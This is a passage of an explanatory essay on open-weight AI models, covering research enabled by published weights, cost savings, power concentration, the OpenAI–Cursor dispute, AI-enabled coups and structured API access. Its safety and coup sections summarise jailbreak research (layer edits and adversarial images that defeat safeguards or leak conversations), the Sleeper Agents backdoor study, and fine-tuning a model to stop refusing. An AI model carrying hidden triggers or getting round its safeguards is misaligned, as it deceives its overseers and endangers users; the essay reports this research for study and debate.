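| Examination | Studies the calculations inside it | 27% | In a limited way |
| Compression | Makes it smaller or less precise so that it runs on cheaper machines | 27% | No |
| Modification | Alters its design, for example to handle longer texts | 16% | No |
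| Continued pretraining | Adds general knowledge with a large new dataset | 8% | No |
| Combination | Joins it to another model, such as one that processes images | 8% | No |
| Hardware benchmarking | Measures how well it runs on different chips | 1% | No |
| Prompting | Sends it questions and studies the answers | Not counted | Yes |

Many papers did several of these things, so the percentages add up to more than 100. The sample included only papers that needed weights, so it doesn't show what share of all AI research needs them.

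A company could let customers do more through its API. OpenAI's API accepted up to 512 megabytes of fine-tuning data and let customers set a few options, but it did not show how the training changed the model. Miller and colleagues think companies limit access partly to protect their trade secrets.

### Inside GPT-2

A researcher with GPT-2's weights can trace how the model processes a sentence. She can record the numbers it computes for "bank" after each layer, and she can switch off part of a layer to see how the probabilities for the next word change. If the model then confuses a river bank with a savings bank, that part was probably helping it use the word "river" to interpret "bank". She cannot do this through an API that returns only text.

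Of the 100 GPT-2 papers that Miller and colleagues reviewed, 49 needed the weights. In one, from 2021, Stanford researchers used GPT-2 to develop prefix-tuning, an alternative to ordinary fine-tuning that leaves the model's own weights unchanged. It trains only a small set of extra numbers, which the model processes before the user's text. The paper has more than 4,000 citations. In 2022, university researchers modified GPT-2 to test FlashAttention, a faster way for a Transformer to calculate how words affect one another. FlashAttention also needs less memory, so models can handle longer texts. At least seven other papers in the sample used it.

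Both papers came out after OpenAI had published the full model, so its nine-month delay did not hold them up. The researchers needed a good model with public weights, and could probably have used another one if OpenAI had never released GPT-2.

### Repeating an experiment

In a 2019 essay in The Gradient, Hugh Zhang gave another scientific reason to publish GPT-2: outsiders should be able to check remarkable claims. An API is enough while the company keeps the same model running, but once it retires the model, nobody outside can repeat earlier experiments. In March 2023 OpenAI gave only a few days' notice that it would close public access to Codex, a programming model that researchers had used in many papers. After researchers complained, OpenAI let approved ones keep using it.

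Outsiders may not even know which model they are testing. According to Miller and colleagues, one group that studied ChatGPT's mathematical ability had to use the website because GPT-4 was not yet available to them through an API. The group couldn't find out exactly which version was answering, or control how randomly it chose its words.

GPT-2's weights have not changed since 2019, so anyone with the original prompts, code and settings can rerun an old experiment and should get nearly the same result. Repeating the training would also require the original data, which none of the eight model families in the review included.

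### Safety findings from outside the companies

Researchers can test through an API whether a model gives dangerous answers. To find out which part of the model produces or prevents those answers, they usually need the weights. Miller and colleagues describe several findings that outsiders could not have made on a closed model:

- Researchers in Singapore identified layers in Llama 2 and Mistral models that were critical to refusing harmful requests. By editing those layers, they made the models harder to trick and kept their performance on harmless requests.
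- Another group found that even a small edit to one layer could make a model give harmful answers on subjects such as biotechnology and finance.
- A third group designed images that controlled a model's answers more than 80% of the time. One image made the model ignore its safeguards, and another made it reveal information from the conversation.

The third group needed the weights to calculate how a slight change to each pixel would affect the model's output. An attacker could use the same method.

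A company's own staff could run all these experiments on a closed model, but then the public would depend on the company to do the work and report the results. EFF, an American digital-rights group, made a similar complaint in February 2019, arguing that OpenAI had warned of GPT-2's dangers while preventing independent researchers from studying them. But EFF asked OpenAI to at least give academics the full model, which would have allowed most of this research without a public download.

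Findings from open models also may not apply to the most capable closed ones. Most models in the review had between 7 and 70 billion weights, which suited university budgets. The best open models of late 2026 are far more capable, but few universities have the hardware to run them.

### Private data, other languages and specialist work

Running a model locally keeps the user's data private, so the user doesn't have to trust a closed developer's promise not to keep it. Miller and colleagues describe a team that adapted Llama 3 to handle images and several languages, then compressed it until it ran on a MacBook and a Xiaomi phone.

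Some organisations with the most sensitive data may still prefer a closed model. Taboga (2026) points out in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* that banks and hospitals often want a supplier they can hold legally responsible, and downloaded weights don't come with one. Taboga, an economist at Italy's central bank, also thinks only a small share of AI customers have the staff and equipment to turn weights into a working service.

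NTIA, the American government's telecommunications agency, notes that people can fine-tune an open model on a language its developer left out. This costs far less than training a new model. Researchers have trained GPT-2 further on Spanish text and Llama 2 on Chinese, using more data than a commercial API would accept. Companies are least likely to serve people whose language has only a few thousand speakers, but this method may work less well for them because their language lacks the plentiful online text available in Spanish and Chinese.

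Specialists have had some success adapting open models to their fields. Researchers at Ohio State University fine-tuned several on chemistry, and one of them beat GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus on many chemistry tasks. Another group combined an open language model with an image model to make SkinGPT-4, which was trained on pictures of skin diseases and doctors' notes and suggests a diagnosis from a photograph. Like the phone and Spanish projects, these were experiments rather than services people relied on.

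*A collective capability boundary in frontier large language models* (2026) compared models on decisions about cancer treatment. The open-weight GLM-5.1 scored 0.325 and cost $3.73 to test, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.372 and cost $20.68. The open models were more cautious, with "hard failure" rates of 4.2% to 7.7%, compared with about 21% for the least cautious closed models. A hospital could get the same answers from GLM-5.1 through an API, so it needs the weights only if it wants to keep patients' records on site or adapt the model.

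### When a supplier raises its prices

A business that depends on a closed model has to accept the developer's prices and loses old versions when the developer retires them. With an open model, it can move to another hosting company or keep running the version it likes for as long as it has the hardware. *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* (Nagle and Yue, 2025) found that 16 companies offered DeepSeek-V3 on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, while only OpenAI and Microsoft offered GPT-5.

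Taboga cites a start-up named Lindy, which reportedly saved several million dollars by moving all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek. Suppliers can keep DeepSeek's prices low because any of them may host the model without paying its developer, so Lindy didn't need its own copy of the weights to benefit from their publication.

### The $24.8 billion that customers did not save

Nagle and Yue tried to estimate what such savings might be worth across the economy, using OpenRouter's prices and usage from May to September 2025. They thought this data covered just under 1% of the market. Closed models processed about 80% of the tokens and earned 96% of the revenue. They cost an average of $1.86 per million tokens, compared with $0.23 for open models, which scored about 90% as well on a difficult science test.

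Alibaba's open model Qwen 235B scored higher than GPT-4.1 on tests of science and programming and cost about a tenth as much, but customers used GPT-4.1 far more.

For each week from June to August, Nagle and Yue looked for closed models that an open one beat on both price and test score, and calculated what customers would have saved by switching. Depending on the test and on how they chose the replacement, total spending would have fallen by 57% to 80%, with a median of 70.6%. They applied the median to a $35.1 billion estimate of the whole market in 2025, based on a business survey, and got savings of $24.8 billion. With other estimates of the market, the savings could have been as high as $48.3 billion.

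The figure depends on the tests measuring everything a customer wants. A company may reasonably pay more for a reliable supplier, or to avoid rewriting software it has adapted to one model. Customers could also have saved some of the money by switching to a newer closed model. Much of the $24.8 billion would have been a transfer from AI companies to their customers rather than new wealth. Closed developers use some of that money to pay for training, an expense that companies hosting someone else's model don't have.

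Nagle and Yue also estimated how much customers had actually saved by using open models. Without those models, their users would have paid between $350 million and $1.23 billion more if they had switched to the cheapest closed model that was at least as good. This estimate is a better measure of what published weights did for customers in 2025, but it may be too low because it assumes that closed developers would have charged the same prices without open competitors.

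Nagle has ties to supporters of open models. He also works for the Linux Foundation, which promotes open-source software. *Open Source AI is Transforming the Economy* (Nagle, 2025) presents a review that Meta commissioned from the foundation on the economic benefits of open-source AI. He and Yue nevertheless published the smaller estimate alongside the larger one.

### Cheaper models in 2026

Many customers have since turned to open models. In January 2026, closed models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI processed 62% of OpenRouter's tokens, according to Taboga. By July their share had fallen to 23%, even though their usage had nearly tripled. Taboga counts only those four companies' closed models, so these figures are not directly comparable with Nagle and Yue's 80%.

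Token counts can exaggerate the benefit. *State of AI* (2026), a study of OpenRouter's traffic, found that customers tended to use closed models for valuable work and open models for large amounts of cheaper work. Mozilla, which makes Firefox and campaigns for open-source AI, reported in July 2026 that open models accounted for about a third of use but 4% of revenue. In its survey, 79% of developers used open models, but only 51% had put one into a working product, compared with 63% for closed models. Closed models were also still better at some difficult work. On a demanding test of AI agents, GPT-5.5 scored 83.4% and the best open model scored 67.9%, according to Carey in *Mozilla Report*.

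An open model is not always much cheaper to use. Kimi K3 cost half as much per output token as GPT-5.6 Sol, but it produced about 130 million tokens on a set of tests for which the median model needed 63 million. Taboga found that running those tests cost only 29% less with Kimi than with GPT-5.6 Sol.

Published weights may also have saved money for people who never used them. Business Standard (2026) reports that the price of running a model as good as GPT-4 fell from about $20 to $0.40 per million tokens in three years, and that Mozilla credits open models with much of the fall. Better chips and competition among closed developers probably helped too, and nobody has measured how much each contributed.

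### What nobody has counted

*Beyond the Binary* (2026) describes research on the economic impact of open-weight models as limited. It points instead to signs of activity, such as the nearly 150,000 open generative AI projects on GitHub in 2024, about twice as many as the year before. That total doesn't show how many of the projects are useful or abandoned.

Nagle and Yue could not measure models that people run on their own computers, where most of the privacy benefits would appear. They also left out fine-tuned models, which account for most of the work on neglected languages and specialist subjects.

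The benefits of published weights can be harder to detect than the harms. If a published model saves a million people $20 each, or $20 million in total, none of them has much reason to tell anyone, whereas a bank that loses $20 million to fraud will probably call the police. To count the savings, researchers have to survey users and work out what they would have done without the model. They need the same comparison to blame the fraud on published weights, but they at least know that the fraud happened.

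Developers who consider only documented cases will therefore tend to underestimate the benefits, though some misuse of downloaded models goes unrecorded too.

Research is especially hard to value. FlashAttention made other models cheaper to train and run, including closed ones, so some of the benefit went to people who had never used GPT-2. Nagle and Yue think the value of such shared knowledge and of fine-tuned models together could exceed the savings they measured, but they could not estimate it.

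## Would restricted access entrench a small elite?

Some people who want developers to publish weights care less about cheaper chatbots or better research than about who will hold power if nobody publishes. Their argument goes like this:

1. Whoever has full access to the most capable AI has a large advantage over everyone else.
2. If developers keep the weights, only a few companies have full access.
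3. Those companies can use their advantage to stop others from catching up.
4. Restricted access therefore leaves a small elite in control, possibly for good.

Restricted access could give a few companies an economic, scientific or political advantage. They might sell the AI that every business needs, and could then raise its price or refuse to supply a rival. They might be the only ones able to study the best models, leaving universities to take their word for the results. Or they might gain power over citizens and governments, for instance by deciding what a billion people may discuss with a chatbot. Any of these could happen without the others, so prices could fall even if universities lost all means of checking the companies' claims.

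Entrenchment also requires lasting power, so a company that leads for a year and then loses to a newcomer was not entrenched.

### Elon Musk and "AI superpower"

When OpenAI's founders announced the laboratory in December 2015, they argued against leaving AI in the hands of a few. Elon Musk told the journalist Steven Levy that the best defence against misuse was to give AI to as many people as possible, so that no "small set of individuals" would have "AI superpower".

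Musk was thinking of Google, which had bought DeepMind the year before. He also ran Tesla, which needed AI for its cars. His later conduct does not fit the principle well. In 2016 he answered "Yup" to the email in which Ilya Sutskever proposed that OpenAI become less open as its AI improved. When the founders discussed setting up a company in 2017, Sutskever warned him that the terms he wanted could give him absolute control over the technology. Musk may have been right about the danger even if he wanted the power himself.

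Many AI safety researchers shared his worry at the time. Krakovna wrote in *Clopen AI* (2016) that people were "justifiably afraid" of concentrating the power to create artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as a person. Others in the same small community thought publishing such a system would be worse. Krakovna wrote for the Future of Life Institute, a charity that Musk had given $10 million.

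In February 2019, EFF argued that OpenAI's handling of GPT-2 could harm AI research. Leading research already needed so much data and computing that a few institutions did most of it, and companies had commercial reasons to keep their datasets and code private. Laboratories still had a reason to publish, because sharing their work earned them respect. EFF warned that if a respected laboratory broke this custom, others might decide that secrecy was acceptable, and AI research could come to resemble an arms race between corporate giants.

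EFF sold no AI and had campaigned for openness for decades, so it had little to gain commercially. Its forecast was largely correct, though GPT-2 may not have been the cause, since companies also began to publish less because their models had become worth a lot of money.

### Microsoft gets the only copy

Microsoft, which had invested $1 billion in OpenAI, announced on 22 September 2020 that it had exclusively licensed GPT-3. Other people could still apply to use GPT-3 through OpenAI's API, but Microsoft was the only outside company that could work directly with the code and weights. In the same announcement, Microsoft promised to "democratize" OpenAI's research. Musk, who had left OpenAI's board in 2018, complained on Twitter that Microsoft had essentially captured OpenAI.

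In an essay in The Gradient, Mark Riedl asked whether a start-up with no income or a humanitarian charity could afford the API, and what would happen if activists wanted to use GPT-3 to campaign for regulation of the technology industry. OpenAI would also see every customer's requests and the model's answers, so it could notice a good idea for a product and build it first.

Riedl expected universities to suffer most. Larger models kept doing better on standard tests, and universities could no longer afford to compete. Their researchers could work on smaller models, but they would need a large company's help with some questions, and the company had no obligation to publish the answers. As a university professor, Riedl was defending his own profession, but he was also well placed to see the problem.

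The licence did not shut others out for long. OpenAI kept the API running and dropped its waiting list in November 2021, and BigScience published BLOOM, a model of GPT-3's size, 22 months after Microsoft's announcement. Riedl's prediction about universities has held up better. According to Konwinski (2026), in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, training a new leading model now costs billions of dollars, and the universities that made many of the original breakthroughs have almost no access to that much computing power.

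Konwinski, a co-founder of the software company Databricks, thinks a few organisations are gaining power by following their incentives, and he does not accuse anyone of plotting it. Some of them may mean well, but he argues that "good intentions are not a governance system."

### Jeremy Howard's argument against licences

In July 2023 a group of researchers, many connected to OpenAI or Google, proposed that governments set safety standards for the most capable models and perhaps require developers to be licensed. Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of fast.ai, which teaches AI programming for free, had reviewed the proposal and thought it could do great damage. His *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023) gives the fullest version of the argument about concentrated power.

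He begins by claiming that nobody can guarantee a general-purpose tool will never do harm. A manufacturer can't make a computer that is incapable of sending a blackmail note. A regulator who insists on a guarantee can therefore allow the public only a narrow service, such as a chat window, while the developer's staff keep the full model.

The staff's advantage then grows, because they can fine-tune the model, study its weights and use it to write training material for the next one. A better product attracts more customers, whose conversations provide more data. Companies such as Google also design their own chips and run their own data centres, so they depend on few suppliers.

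Once access is restricted, everyone who wants power has a reason to get the full model. A criminal can steal the weights or blackmail somebody into copying them. A government or large company can train its own model, which Howard thought would cost about $100 million. An ambitious person can seek a job at the developer or on the board that issues the licences. That board would decide who may build the most powerful technology in the world, and the companies it was supposed to supervise would try hard to influence it, a problem called regulatory capture.

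Howard argues that if AI stops improving, licences will do some harm to competition and little good, but that if it becomes enormously powerful, they will have left it under the control of a few people whom nobody can resist. He would rather regulate how AI is used, for example by requiring safety checks before anyone connects it to sensitive infrastructure, and by guarding the laboratories where someone could make a dangerous pathogen.

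Howard's claim that controls are futile weakens his argument that they would entrench an elite. He says that weights are easy to steal and that volunteers could train large models by linking their gaming computers over the internet. If he is right, a few companies could not keep others out for long. He replies that thieves, criminals and big states would get the model while law-abiding people went without. That would be bad, but it is different from rule by a handful of AI companies. No volunteer network has yet trained a leading model, and the cost of training one has risen far beyond his figure of $100 million, so the companies' position looks stronger now than it did to him.

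Howard's second future is also dangerous if developers publish, because AI that could make its owners more powerful than a state would be alarming in anybody's hands. He trusts that most people would use it to create and protect, but whether that would be enough depends on whether defenders can keep up with attackers.

Howard seems to have had little money at stake when he wrote the essay. According to *What on earth is going on with AI?*, fast.ai was self-funded and took no grants. That December he co-founded Answer.AI, which builds products on existing models and so benefits when good ones are free. He had already expressed his view of power about six weeks before the essay, when Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) argued in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* that the people who control a technology are usually more dangerous than the technology.

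In a 2026 post reproduced by Willison (2026), Howard suggested a simple way to slow AI that improves itself. The company with the best model would agree not to use it to develop more advanced AI, but everybody else could. He complained that Anthropic was doing the reverse. He also said that he did not want a slowdown, and his rule would probably not cause one. A rival could use the best model to build a better one, and would then have to stop using its own model for AI development. But the lead would keep passing from one company to another, which would deal with the feedback loop he had worried about in 2023. The leading company could also give others this access without publishing its weights.

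### Who signed the letter?

In a 2024 essay, Mark Zuckerberg gave avoiding concentrated power as one of the main reasons for publishing Llama. In 2023, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, had accused the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic of lobbying that would leave a small number of companies in control of AI. LeCun expected people to get most of their information through AI assistants, and thought they would need a wide choice of assistants for the same reason they need a free press.

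LeCun's employer was giving models away and competing with all three companies. But he had supported open research for years before Llama, and he doubted that language models would ever reach human intelligence. On that view, publishing a language model carries little risk, so there is little to weigh against the danger of monopoly. Many of his opponents disagreed with him about how capable AI would become, rather than about monopoly.

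By July 2026 most of the industry was making this argument. More than 200 companies and organisations, including Nvidia, Google, Amazon, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX, signed Microsoft's open letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). It says that competition keeps the gains from AI "broadly shared rather than concentrated in a few hands", and that open weights protect customers from depending on a single supplier. It also argues on safety grounds that if everyone relies on a few closed models, a fault or break-in at one company affects them all.

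*Open Questions On Open Weights*, by Scott Alexander of the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes the stakes for ordinary users as the difference between "free yeomen" and "corporate serfs". People who have the weights own their AI, whereas customers of OpenAI or Anthropic can use it only on the company's terms. Alexander noted that Anthropic was the most prominent company missing from the letter. Anthropic had said it supported open-weight models without dangerous capabilities.

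The letter's signatories ask the government not to restrict open weights. They include many of the world's largest companies, which are unlikely to have joined a campaign against their own power. Microsoft, Google and Amazon rent out the computers on which customers run open models, and Nvidia sells the chips. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which also signed, argues that free code makes it cheaper to start a company and so reduces concentration. It invests in start-ups, which would have lower costs. The letter doesn't commit any signatory to publishing its best model, and OpenAI and Google both kept theirs private.

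Artzi makes a similar complaint in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions*. He thinks there are good arguments for open models, including the danger of concentrated power, but that commercial interests drive much of the debate and hide its difficulties. One difficulty is that open-source software depends on contributed work, and programmers can contribute their time far more easily than a billion dollars' worth of computing.

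### Free weights and rented computers

The most serious objection is that publishing weights would not take power away from the few companies that have too much of it. Widder, Whittaker and West (2023), in *Open (for Business)*, argued that companies often use "open" as a marketing term and that the public gets less from it than they suggest. Their central point, quoted by Wladawsky-Berger (2023), is that AI relies on costly resources "currently pooled in the hands of a few large tech companies".

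Widder and colleagues developed the case in *Nature* as *Why 'open' AI systems are actually closed, and why this matters* (2024). They went through what it takes to build and sell an AI system:

- **Compute.** Training a large model takes thousands of specialised chips. Nvidia sells most of them, and its software works best on its own hardware.
- **Data and labour.** Companies with popular products collect information that nobody else has. They also pay large numbers of people to label examples and grade answers.
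- **Programming tools.** Most developers use PyTorch, which Meta created, or TensorFlow, which Google did. Outsiders who build with these tools produce work that the companies can easily put into their own products.
- **Distribution.** A new model has to reach customers, and the biggest companies already own the cloud services, phones and office programs that those customers use.

Published weights provide none of these. Widder and colleagues accept that open models let people inspect, reuse and extend existing work, but conclude that openness alone does not make power less concentrated. Companies may even gain power by talking about openness, if this persuades governments not to regulate them. Whittaker runs the foundation behind the messaging app Signal, and West helps lead the AI Now Institute, which campaigns against the power of large technology companies. Both write as critics, but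 neither sells a rival model.

Google gives away Android's basic software, which manufacturers have put on about 67% of the world's mobile phones. Armilla AI's *The AI Market Will Not Belong to Five Models* explains that Google makes its money from search, the app store and other parts that it controls. Armilla, which sells insurance against AI failures, concludes that free software makes one layer of a technology cheap and moves the profit to the layer next to it. If models become free, the profit may go to whoever rents out the computers that run them.

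The difference in computing also means that two organizations with the same weights may have very unequal power. Suppose each copy of a model needs eight processors. A company with 100,000 processors can run 12,500 copies at once, while a university with 80 can run ten. Both can ask the model for advice, but only the company can set thousands of copies to work on a research problem or a political campaign.

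Supporters of open weights can reasonably reply that a business needs far less computing to use a model than to train one, and that it can choose among many hosts that compete on price. Publishing a model therefore weakens its developer's power over customers, even if Nvidia profits either way. Microsoft and the other signatories partly accept the objection, since they also ask in their letter for more computing, datasets and testing tools for start-ups and researchers.

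Widder and colleagues are right that publishing model weights is not enough to prevent a small elite from becoming entrenched. That is a reason to take other measures as well, but only a weak reason to withhold the weights.

### A closer race

Nick Bostrom, then a philosopher at Oxford, argued in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017) that publishing source code, scientific results and perhaps capabilities helps competitors catch up with the leader. This makes a monopoly less likely, as Musk had wanted, but creates a different problem by making the race closer.

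Suppose a company expects to build very advanced AI six months before anyone else, and a thorough safety test would take three months. It can run the test and still finish first. If openness cuts its lead to one month, it can no longer do both. Bostrom feared that winning the race might become incompatible with any safety method that caused a delay or limited the AI's performance. His main concern was that competitors would accept a higher risk of catastrophe to finish sooner.

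Bostrom expected more openness to be mostly beneficial in the short term but found its later effects complex, and he did not conclude that secrecy was best. He thought the effects also depended on what a developer was open about. Sharing safety techniques or stating what goals an AI will have seemed likely to help in both the short and the long run, because neither speeds up competitors much.

Events since 2017 support him only in part. Chinese companies that publish their models have stayed within months of the closed ones, so the leaders have less time. But closed developers have also raced one another. Google rushed to launch Bard because of ChatGPT, whose weights OpenAI had never published. A leader also has to choose to use its extra months for safety, and a company with a long lead and no competitors might instead use them to make itself harder to catch.

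### Who decides, and who can build?

Giving everyone a dangerous tool does not give them any say over how their neighbours use it. Seger and colleagues made this point when they distinguished wider use from wider governance. Shevlane applied it to the customs of AI research. If scientists simply upload each advance, the public never decides collectively what AI to develop or who should have it, and governments step in only after the most important questions have been settled. The researchers who release the work are still a small group deciding for everyone.

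Advocates of open weights can reply that a company consults the public no more when it withholds a model than when it publishes one, and that publication at least ends the company's control over the model.

Alexander once opposed OpenAI's plan to publish its work. He and others then imagined advanced AI as a clever algorithm that, if leaked, would let anyone who had it run a leading laboratory. He is now neutral, partly because it turned out that people with a model's weights "can use it but not improve upon it". He finds this reassuring because open models stay about six months behind closed ones, which gives the world some warning.

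But the point that reassures Alexander ought to worry Howard, because if people who download a model can never build a better one, the developers of the next model remain a small elite however many old ones they give away. Alexander's statement is mostly right for an individual with a laptop but too strong for companies, which do improve published models by training them further. In March 2026, the maker of Cursor, a popular program for writing code with AI, confirmed that it had built its Composer 2 model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5.

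### Prices fell and the leader changed

DeepSeek offers the best evidence that an outsider can challenge the leading companies. In May 2024 it published its V2 model and sold access to it very cheaply. That month, Alibaba cut the price of one of its models by 97%, and Baidu made two of its models free. When DeepSeek published R1 in January 2025, it charged $2.19 per million output tokens, while OpenAI charged $60 for o1. OpenAI cut the price of o1's successor, o3, by 80% that June.

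DeepSeek was one of several causes of the price cuts. Google was also selling capable models cheaply, and every developer was learning to run models more efficiently. But because other hosts could sell DeepSeek's models too, no company could expect to remove the cheap alternative by buying DeepSeek or persuading it to raise its price. The price cuts suggest that a few companies cannot charge whatever they like, at least for abilities that an open model has matched.

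Market shares are less encouraging. In *2025: The State of Generative AI in the Enterprise*, Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, estimated each developer's share of business spending on language models.

| Developer | 2023 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 50% | 27% |
| Anthropic | 12% | 40% |
| Google | 7% | 21% |
| All three | 69% | 88% |

Regulators often measure concentration by squaring each company's percentage share of the market and adding the results. A monopoly scores 10,000, and American regulators call a market highly concentrated above 1,800. These three companies alone bring the 2025 total to 2,770. The leading group became more dominant, but no company's place in it was secure. OpenAI lost almost half its share in two years. Anthropic, founded in 2021, joined the group, although it needed billions of dollars from Amazon and Google to do so.

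Customers have since moved a great deal of work to open models, but those models still earn only a small share of the revenue. A developer needs revenue, or a rich owner, to train its next model. Cheap open models therefore reduce what the leading closed developers can charge for last year's abilities, but don't give anyone else the money to overtake them.

### OpenAI and Cursor

Cursor had let users choose among models from several companies, including OpenAI. In June 2026 Musk's SpaceX, which had merged with his AI company xAI in February, agreed to buy Anysphere, the start-up that makes Cursor. SpaceX paid $60 billion in shares, Shah and Kalia reported for Reuters. The purchase closed on 14 August, according to Channel Insider's *OpenAI to Cut Cursor Off From Its Models After SpaceX Acquisition*.

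Two weeks later, *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) announced that OpenAI intended to end the contract. OpenAI proposed to cut off access on 12 November, giving the longest notice the contract allowed, and said it would not supply Cursor with future models, such as Astra. It said it could not trust SpaceX to follow its terms of service. It accused Twitter, now part of SpaceX, of breaking a contract after Musk bought the company, and said Musk had admitted under oath that xAI had violated OpenAI's terms.

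OpenAI also had a commercial motive. Its coding tool, Codex, competes with Cursor, and Fortune (2026) reported that SpaceX had bought Cursor to compete with the coding tools of OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Google. IDC's *OpenAI's Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026) described OpenAI as using access to its models to compete. OpenAI made the decision five weeks after signing the letter about not leaving customers dependent on one supplier.

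This is very close to what Riedl feared in 2020. A company that owns a popular model can withdraw it from a competitor, and people who have done nothing wrong lose something they relied on. If OpenAI had published the weights, SpaceX could have kept running the model.

The case is weaker evidence that a small elite can keep outsiders out. OpenAI was fighting another member of that elite, since SpaceX was worth about $2.64 trillion when it agreed to the purchase and was already training a model with Cursor. Cursor could also build on open models, as it had with Kimi. IDC noted that Cursor's users could still reach supported OpenAI models by paying OpenAI directly and entering their own API key. A small start-up with no model of its own and no rich owner would have had much more to fear from the same letter.

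### Could a few people use AI to seize a country?

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar for the research organisation Forethought, examines the most extreme political version of the argument. People trying to seize power illegally have always needed soldiers to obey and officials to keep working, and both can refuse. A coup in Moscow in August 1991 failed partly because troops would not storm the parliament building. If AI could do the work of soldiers and officials, a leader might no longer need their consent.

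Davidson and colleagues identified three ways in which AI would make a coup easier. Published weights would help with each to a different extent.

| Danger | How it might happen | What published weights could do |
|---|---|---|
| AI that obeys one leader | A president replaces soldiers and officials with AI systems that follow only his orders | Almost nothing; citizens could run the same model but not command the army's copies |
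| Secret loyalty | Someone trains a hidden allegiance into a model that the government or army later uses | Let outsiders search for it, if the published model is the one in use |
| Exclusive access | A few people alone have AI that is exceptionally good at strategy, hacking or designing weapons | Give others similar abilities, if they get the weights in time and have enough computers |

A search for secret loyalty might fail even with access to the model's weights. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to write safe code when its instructions gave the year as 2023 and to insert flaws when they gave it as 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. Researchers who have the weights can look inside the model for signs of hidden behaviour like this, but they can't yet be sure of finding it if they don't already know about it. An army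 would also probably alter a published model before using it, and keep its own version secret.

Open weights seem most useful against exclusive access, because that danger depends on other people not having comparable AI. An open model that arrives four months late can still help customers whom a company is overcharging, but it can't help stop a coup that takes a weekend. Davidson and colleagues were especially concerned about a developer whose AI did its own research, since it might improve so fast that a lead of a few months became overwhelming. The developer would also have far more computers than anyone trying to resist it.

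Publishing a strong model could also help people plan coups in smaller countries. A colonel could download the model, train it to stop refusing, and ask it for help in private. A company that kept the weights to itself might notice his requests and close his account, but it could not be trusted to do so if its own chief executive were planning the coup.

Davidson and colleagues recommended other precautions. They said developers should train their models to refuse to help with a coup, whoever asks, and let independent experts check the models for hidden loyalties. They also said governments should buy AI from more than one supplier, and several independent groups should have access to strong capabilities so that no person or office has them alone. A legislature could then have AI as capable as the president's without anyone publishing the weights.

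## Can access be widened without publishing the weights?

With GPT-2, OpenAI could either give people a copy of the model or share it with only a few research partners. In June 2020 it chose an option between these for GPT-3, keeping the weights on its own computers and letting approved customers send the model text through an API. Customers could build GPT-3 into their products, while OpenAI could watch how they used it, change the rules or close their accounts.

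The API began as a way for OpenAI staff to experiment with the model, not as a safety measure. Cameron, one of the OpenAI employees Shevlane interviewed, said that staff built it around January 2020 and then realised that it might be good enough to sell. At the launch, OpenAI (2020) gave three reasons for not publishing the weights. Sales would help pay for its research, few organisations could afford to run such a large model, and the company could respond if people misused it.

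Customers had to pass a review before launching an application built on GPT-3. OpenAI asked who would use it, how open-ended it was and what the customer would do about misuse. *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) gives the example of a chatbot that only answers maths questions. The customer could put a few sample exchanges before each user's question, including one in which the chatbot declined to name a presidential candidate because it only did maths, in the hope that GPT-3 would continue the pattern. OpenAI could see from the requests if the customer later removed the samples. Reviewing and monitoring applications in this way meant that OpenAI could allow a maths tutor and forbid a spam generator, even though both used the same model.

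At first, OpenAI admitted only a very limited number of the tens of thousands of applicants to its academic programme, giving priority to research on fairness and representation. But many people would also have been unable to use published weights. Connor Leahy told Shevlane that running a model of GPT-3's size required hardware worth hundreds of thousands of dollars, and agreed that an API was in some ways more open.

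### Lending the tool

Shevlane calls this kind of arrangement structured access. A model's weights are both information that people can copy and study and a tool they can use. Publishing the weights gives people both, whereas an API lets them use the tool without learning enough to build an altered version.

He argues that developers can't achieve the same control by withholding selected pieces of information, because once users know enough to run a model, they can use it for anything. For this reason he does not count GPT-2's staged release as structured access. The smaller models were worse at everything, not only at writing fake news, and anyone who downloaded them could alter them.

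A developer that wants to prevent a particular use can change the model or choose its customers. To stop people using a language model for medical diagnosis, for example, it could remove medical text from the training data or turn away customers who want to diagnose patients. It must also prevent users from undoing these controls by retraining the model or training a copy on its answers. Limits on the number of requests make copying harder. Shevlane compares such controls to those of laboratories that make DNA to order and check orders for the ingredients of a biological weapon.

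Controlled access doesn't work if people can download an equally good model elsewhere. GPT-3 was harder to copy than GPT-2 because training it took over 100 times as much computation, a protection Shevlane calls a "compute moat". Google could not lend enough chips to EleutherAI, a group that was trying to replicate GPT-3. The group was ready to give up when CoreWeave offered it the use of processors the company planned to buy, but a global chip shortage then delayed the deliveries. In February 2022, about two years after OpenAI trained GPT-3, EleutherAI's best model was still a ninth the size of GPT-3.

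BigScience published BLOOM that July, so the public waited about two years for a model as large as GPT-3, compared with four to seven months for GPT-2. Cameron had expected the moat to last "a year, at best".

Restricting access could still work when other companies had similar models, as long as they restricted access too. Cohere, a Canadian company, and AI21 sold access to such models under rules similar to OpenAI's. AI21 had evidently worked from OpenAI's rules, because some mentions of AI21's name in its terms of use linked to OpenAI's charter.

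### Five kinds of access

Developers have since used or proposed several ways of giving people more than samples but less than unrestricted weights.

| Form | Who gets in | What they can do | Who can shut them out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public API | Anyone who accepts the terms and pays | Send requests and receive answers | The developer |
| Fine-tuning through an API | Customers | Adapt the model with their own data, within set limits | The developer, which also keeps the adapted version |
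| Research-only licence | Researchers whom the developer approves | Run, study and alter the weights for non-commercial work | In practice nobody, once they have the files |
| Deeper research access | Researchers whom the developer approves | Study the model's internal calculations without a copy | The developer |
| Vetted access to dangerous capabilities | People and organisations that pass checks | Get help that the public version refuses to give | The developer, and sometimes a government |

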